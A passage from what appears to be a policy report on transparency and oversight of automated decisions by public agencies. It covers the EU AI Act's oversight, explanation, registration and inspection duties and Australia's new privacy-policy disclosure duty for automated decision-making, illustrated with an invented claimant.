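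That is a reasonable reading of the article, but an authority would find it hard to enforce. One bad decision does not show that an official was biased towards the computer's answer, and sometimes nobody can agree on what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to rely on experts, who could look at the instructions and working conditions and use time stamps to check whether officials had paid attention.

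The Act's division of duties between vendors and agencies also fits the causes of automation bias poorly. Article 14 makes the vendor responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, while the agency controls workload, training and whether staff fear trouble for disagreeing with the software. Laux and Ruschemeier would hold both responsible. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion.

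Even when the vendor and the agency comply with both articles, a decision may still count as solely automated under data protection law.

### What claimants and the public can see

An agency must tell people when it uses a high-risk system from the Act's list to make or assist a decision about them. Under Article 86, a person can then ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions, such as Joan's refusal, that have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

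This right fills part of a gap in data protection law, because it also covers decisions in which an official played a real part. It applies only where EU law does not already give the person such a right, and other laws can restrict it. The agency must explain the system's "role", but Joan may learn less from that than from being told that a job she never held added eight points to her score.

Article 27 also requires a public agency to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and how anyone can complain. The agency can reuse parts of its data protection assessment, and the AI Office will supply a questionnaire. The agency sends the result to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval, so this duty is much weaker than Green's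 proposal to require approval before use.

The public gets a summary through an EU database. Article 49 requires the vendor to register the system and the agency to register its use, and an agency that finds the vendor has not registered a system may not use it. The entry includes the instructions for use and a short description of the data and operating logic, so Joan could look up the expected accuracy of her score without a freedom of information request. California's inventory relied on agencies' own reports, whereas here the vendor's and agency's entries can be checked against each other.

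Vendors and agencies register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Unlike public entries, these omit the vendor's instructions and the summary of the agency's rights assessment. A migrant could not look up the system that scored their visa application. Secrecy about some of the warning signs these systems look for may be justified, but it is harder to justify hiding a system's existence from the public.

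### What the authorities can inspect

| Material | Who can get it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and training, validation and test data | Market surveillance authority | Necessary for its tasks |
| Source code | Market surveillance authority | Reasoned request; needed to assess compliance; other checks exhausted or insufficient |
| Documents and information held under the Act | Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Necessary for their work; they ask the market surveillance authority |
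| Logs | The agency keeps those under its control; authorities can ask for them | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities the first two powers. An authority can obtain source code only after it has tried to answer its questions from the documents, data and tests. This order suits trained models, because their code reveals little. The authority must keep what it receives confidential, and neither Joan nor a group like Civio gains access to the code.

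Since the 2026 amendments, equality bodies and similar authorities request documents under Article 77 from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the vendor or agency if necessary, "without undue delay". They can still ask a company directly where another law allows it. If the documents do not show whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. For an equality body without its own engineers, a test could be more useful than the documents.

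The six-month minimum for logs is short. One Michigan claimant learned of the fraud findings against her only years after the state began taking her money. An agency that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them by then.

An investigation may also involve two regulators. If an AI company sells an agency a system built on its own model, the AI Office will usually supervise the company while the national authority supervises the agency. In Joan's case, the vendor and the model's developer are separate companies, so the national authority would supervise both the vendor and the agency, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on the language model.

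### Putting more into the contract

An agency can ask for more than the Act requires, and can do so before December 2027. Public buyers working with the European Commission have drafted model contract clauses for AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn many of the Act's requirements into promises from the vendor to the agency, which the agency could enforce itself without waiting for a regulator. They also cover audits and the vendor's help in explaining individual results. The clauses are voluntary, and leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract.

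*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agencies also specify how people will work with the system. It sorts the requirements into five groups: explanations, human control, users' skills and workload, records, and changes in the system's behaviour. Under one sample requirement for case-handling software, an official must be able to override every recommendation, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision. The vendor would have to demonstrate this before delivery, in realistic scenarios with the kind of staff who will use the system.

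Such a trial could show that an override button takes too long to use. The proposal also includes approval of model updates, which would have given Joan's agency a chance to stop the March retraining. But it sets no target for catching errors, so an agency would have to add its own test with known mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues have not yet tried the proposal in a real purchase.

### The argument over the delay

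The official reason for the postponement is that companies did not yet have the technical standards for complying. Many member states had also not set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others. A vendor that designed its product in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the remaining standards were published.

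Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which face high-risk rules for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments did too little for industry. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, supported simpler rules but were concerned about postponing the core protections while AI was changing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed a plan to stop requiring vendors to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The final law kept that requirement, but vendors no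 longer have to publish a summary of their reasons for that judgment.

The case for delay is strong for the vendor's design duties, which depend on the missing standards, but much weaker for the agency's duties. An agency can tell Joan that software helped to refuse her claim, and give her caseworker enough time to read the file, without a technical standard.

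## Australia's duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and larger companies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with software. The duty covers spreadsheets as well as AI, and it can apply even if an official makes the final decision. But it does not require an agency to tell people that software played a part in their own case.

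### Three conditions and three disclosures

Parliament added the duty to the Privacy Act in 2024, as Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9. It applies when all three of these conditions hold:

- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests;
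- the program uses personal information about that person.

The privacy policy must then state the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help a person make.

Most benefit decisions will meet the second condition, because the law gives the grant or refusal of a statutory benefit as an example. Favourable decisions and failures to decide also count. In less obvious cases, the person's circumstances matter. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the Act, gives the example of a rideshare company that suspends accounts automatically. A suspension might barely affect most customers but seriously affect one who relies on the service to reach medical appointments.

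"Computer program" is a broad term that includes fixed-rule software, machine learning and chatbots. A program like Spain's BOSCO would count in Australia but would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act and the rules in California and Canada. The aged care funding algorithm would also count, although the health department says it is not AI.

According to OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the duty applies to every relevant decision made from 10 December, even if the organisation arranged for the program years earlier. Canada's directive, by contrast, leaves out many systems from before April 2020.

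### Who has "arranged for" a bought program

An agency that buys a system must disclose its automated decisions even if the vendor runs it. In a hypothetical example from the OAIC, a National Taxation Authority uses a company's software, EzyTax, to approve or reject refund applications. The authority must disclose these decisions because it has arranged for EzyTax to make them. A company that develops and hosts such software but does not use it may only be operating it, rather than arranging for it to make decisions, according to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The OAIC published the paper in May to gather views before writing its guidance.

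An organisation can also "arrange for" a program without buying one. The guidance gives the example of an employer who lets staff use an AI chat tool to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions. By the same reasoning, a benefits office that lets caseworkers assess claims with a free chatbot would have to disclose this. It is less clear whether an office has arranged for a chatbot that caseworkers use without permission.

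The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, feared that vendors would have to monitor their customers. BSA (2026) argued in its response to the issues paper that vendors usually cannot see what decisions customers make with their products. The final guidance, which the regulator announced on 30 September in OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), largely resolves this concern. The regulator asks organisations to keep oversight of the outside programs they use, and generally expects the duty to disclose to stay with the organisation that makes the decision.

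That is a sensible place for the duty, but an agency may know little about how its vendor's product works. The law firm Maddocks, in *Automated decision making* (2026), told agencies to look for automation "baked in" to their processes and to leave enough time to question their service providers. In the invented case of Joan Pryce, if the vendor did not mention that it used a language model, the agency might disclose the return-to-work score but not the medical summary. The duty gives the agency a good reason to question the vendor, but the vendor has to answer only if a contract requires it.

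### Software that advises an official

A program's contribution is "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in helping a person decide, and "directly" related if it has a direct connection with the decision. The OAIC gives the example of a domestic violence hotline that uses a spreadsheet formula to score callers. If the score is a key factor in how a worker decides which caller to attend to first, it meets both tests, and the hotline has to disclose it.

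If the formula only works out callers' ages from their dates of birth, it may be directly but not substantially related to the decision. The worker still has to judge what someone's age means for the urgency of their call. But simple arithmetic can settle a case, as Robodebt's income averaging often did. The test therefore has to depend on how much people rely on a result, however easy it is to calculate.

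In the third example, staff at a fictional National Aged-Care Insurance Agency use a chatbot called GPTea to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether they are eligible. A person always makes the final decision. In May the regulator asked the public whether this use was substantially and directly related to the decision, but did not give its own answer.

The September guidance clearly indicates that the duty covers GPTea's use in aged care. The OAIC now says that the duty can apply to advice and to decisions that a person reviews. In its closest example, a college uses software to rank scholarship applicants. The panel can disregard the ranking, but the college must still disclose the software because the panel considers its recommendations. The same reasoning applies to aged care staff who consider GPTea's recommendations.

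The duty is harder to apply to a summary that makes no recommendation. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, using AI to summarise a document will not generally trigger the duty unless the summary is used to make or substantially inform a significant decision. The summary of Joan's medical file would probably trigger it, because her caseworker used the summary to check the score.

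Under the guidance, relevant factors also include how heavily reviewers rely on the software's output in practice, how likely they are to override it, and whether they can see the reasons for it. In one example, staff at an online marketplace can reverse account suspensions made by the software but rarely do, because they consider it highly accurate. An agency therefore cannot avoid disclosure by giving staff a power to override the software that they never use.

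### Industry and advocates disagree about scope

BSA had asked for a much narrower rule. It wanted "substantially" to cover only software that replaces human decision-making, wholly or to a large extent, where nobody can review the output and change the result. Tools that sort or rank, such as one that lists loan applications by creditworthiness, would be exempt.

The group's concern about clutter is reasonable, because organisations use software for almost everything and a privacy policy that listed all of it would help nobody. But sorting applications by creditworthiness, unlike sorting them by date received, involves a judgement about each applicant, and an official with time for only twenty files will never reach the rest. Under the industry's test, a tool like the UK Home Office's IPIC could probably go undisclosed, because officials can read the case files and reject its recommendations.

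Jayden Spudvilas-Powell, who founded a civic-legal lab that studies administrative decisions, argued that if software quietly moves someone into a higher-risk queue, they should be able to see this and challenge poor data. His post is quoted in techpartner.news' *OAIC seeks input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*. The final guidance only partly meets this demand, because an agency may have to disclose that it sorts claims by risk but need not tell claimants which queue they are in.

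As Maddocks points out, the regulator's guidance does not bind agencies, so a court could prefer a reading closer to the industry's over the regulator's broad one.

### What Joan Pryce could learn from a privacy policy

If Joan's agency were Australian, its privacy policy might say: "We use computer programs to help decide claims for disability benefit. They use your health information and work history." This would cover most of what the law expressly requires without mentioning the score, the threshold of 60, the vendor or the March retraining.

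The OAIC expects policies to be specific enough to mean something to a reasonable person, to identify sensitive information such as health data, and to help people challenge decisions. But organisations may group similar decisions and types of information together. A policy written this way could have disclosed that Robodebt's software compared recipients' income records without disclosing that it averaged their income.

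Even a short entry could help Joan by telling her that the software used her work history. She could then use her existing rights under the Privacy Act to request her information and ask for corrections. She might discover the job that belonged to a different Joan Pryce. But she would first have to think of reading the agency's privacy policy, because her refusal letter need not mention software.

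The new duty does not give people the right to know when automated decision-making uses their information in a way that could affect them, although 89 per cent of Australians in the regulator's research thought they should have that right. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty includes no obligation to notify people and no right to request an explanation or contest a decision. HopgoodGanim Lawyers add that it creates no general right to human review. People can still challenge a government decision in the ordinary ways, such as through an appeal or a complaint to the Ombudsman.

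Organisations also don't have to publish commercially confidential details. This limit comes from an addendum to the bill's explanatory memorandum, not the text of the three principles. The OAIC interprets it narrowly, as protecting only information whose release could harm the organisation's commercial interests, and does not treat the use of a program as a secret in itself. BSA wanted confirmation that companies could keep source code, model weights and training data private, but they were never likely to have to reveal these, since the law requires them to disclose only *kinds* of information and decisions.

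### Western Australia's stronger rule

Western Australia has gone further since 1 July 2026. Principle 10 of its Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024 applies when a body covered by the Act uses automation and personal information to make a significant decision about someone. According to the OAIC, the body must notify the person, explain on request how it uses the automation, and let them ask for human intervention.

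Suppose a Perth resident receives two refusals based on automated scores, one from a state body covered by this Act and one from a federal agency. The state body would tell her that it had used automation, and she could ask how. To learn about the federal agency's use of automation, she would have to read its privacy policy, perhaps while her time to appeal was running out.

The weaker federal duty is easier to defend for private companies than for benefit agencies. Companies would otherwise have to send a great many notices, while benefit agencies already write to the people they refuse and could add a sentence about software at little cost.

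### A search of 23 agencies' websites

Federal agencies already had to publish some of this information under the Freedom of Information Act's Information Publication Scheme, which requires them to publish what they do and the information they use to make decisions affecting the public. The commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, said in OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* that the scheme requires agencies to make information about their decision-making available.

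In October 2025 her office checked how well they were doing this. It examined the websites of 23 agencies, all of which had legal authority to automate decisions, as RIMPA's *Automated Decision-Making and FOI* (2026) describes. The OAIC reports three results:

| What the review found | Share | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed automated decision-making under the scheme | 17% | 4 |
| Likely to be using it, according to outside sources, but had not disclosed it | 9% | 2 |
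| Use could not be identified | 74% | 17 |

MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reports that Tydd told a conference in August that only four of the 23 had disclosed their use. The other 19 may not all have broken the rules, because a law that allows an agency to automate a decision does not oblige it to do so. Some of the 17 agencies in the last group may never have used the power, and so had no use to disclose, while others may have been using it without saying so. Reviewers who looked only at public sources could not tell which agencies had used it. If they were right about the two likely users, the number that failed to disclose could be anything from two to 19.

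The review may also have missed many bought systems. It selected agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, but agencies do not generally need such authority for software that only recommends or summarises. An agency could therefore regularly use a vendor's risk scores and not be among the 23 agencies selected.

Under the regulator's first recommendation, every authorised agency would publish the statute that gives it the power to automate decisions and state whether or not it uses automation. This would make the results much easier to interpret. The new privacy duty requires less, because an agency with no relevant programs can leave the subject out of its policy. When a policy doesn't mention automation, readers will still be unable to tell whether the agency has no relevant programs or has failed to disclose them.

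### Investigations and penalties

The Privacy Act covers federal agencies, companies with a turnover above $3 million a year and some other organisations, and the commissioner can investigate both agencies and companies. Section 44 lets the commissioner require anyone believed to hold relevant documents to produce them, so an investigator could go to an agency's vendor when the agency doesn't have the answer. A power like this would have helped in Ontario, where the privacy commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company behind McMaster University's exam software. A vendor based overseas may still be hard to compel.

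After an investigation, the commissioner can make a formal determination that an agency or company must change its conduct. The review of the 23 agencies under the publication scheme, which applies only to government, ended in recommendations.

Section 13K of the Act now lists a breach of Principle 1.7 among the grounds for penalties over faulty privacy policies. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, by the business adviser Neely (2026), puts the maximum at $66,000 for a policy that lacks required content, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm.

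On 3 December, a week before the new duty was due to start, OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices. An infringement notice sets a penalty that the recipient can pay to avoid going to court, while a compliance notice requires the recipient to fix the problem. According to Crotty (2026), the notices went to businesses. They followed a check of 60 organisations that began in January and focused particularly on high-risk ones, including some with earlier data breaches.

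These first cases do not show how the penalties would work against a federal department. A fine would mostly move public money from one part of government to another, so a published finding or an order for the department to change its practices may have more effect.

Undisclosed systems will also be harder to find than the faults in that first check. A reader can tell from the policy alone that a complaints procedure is missing, because every policy needs one, but a policy that omits a scoring program looks the same as one from an agency that has no such program. To find the omission, the regulator would have to compare policies with purchasing records and complaints, or require agencies to list their systems. It could start with the 17 agencies whose use of automation it could not identify in 2025.
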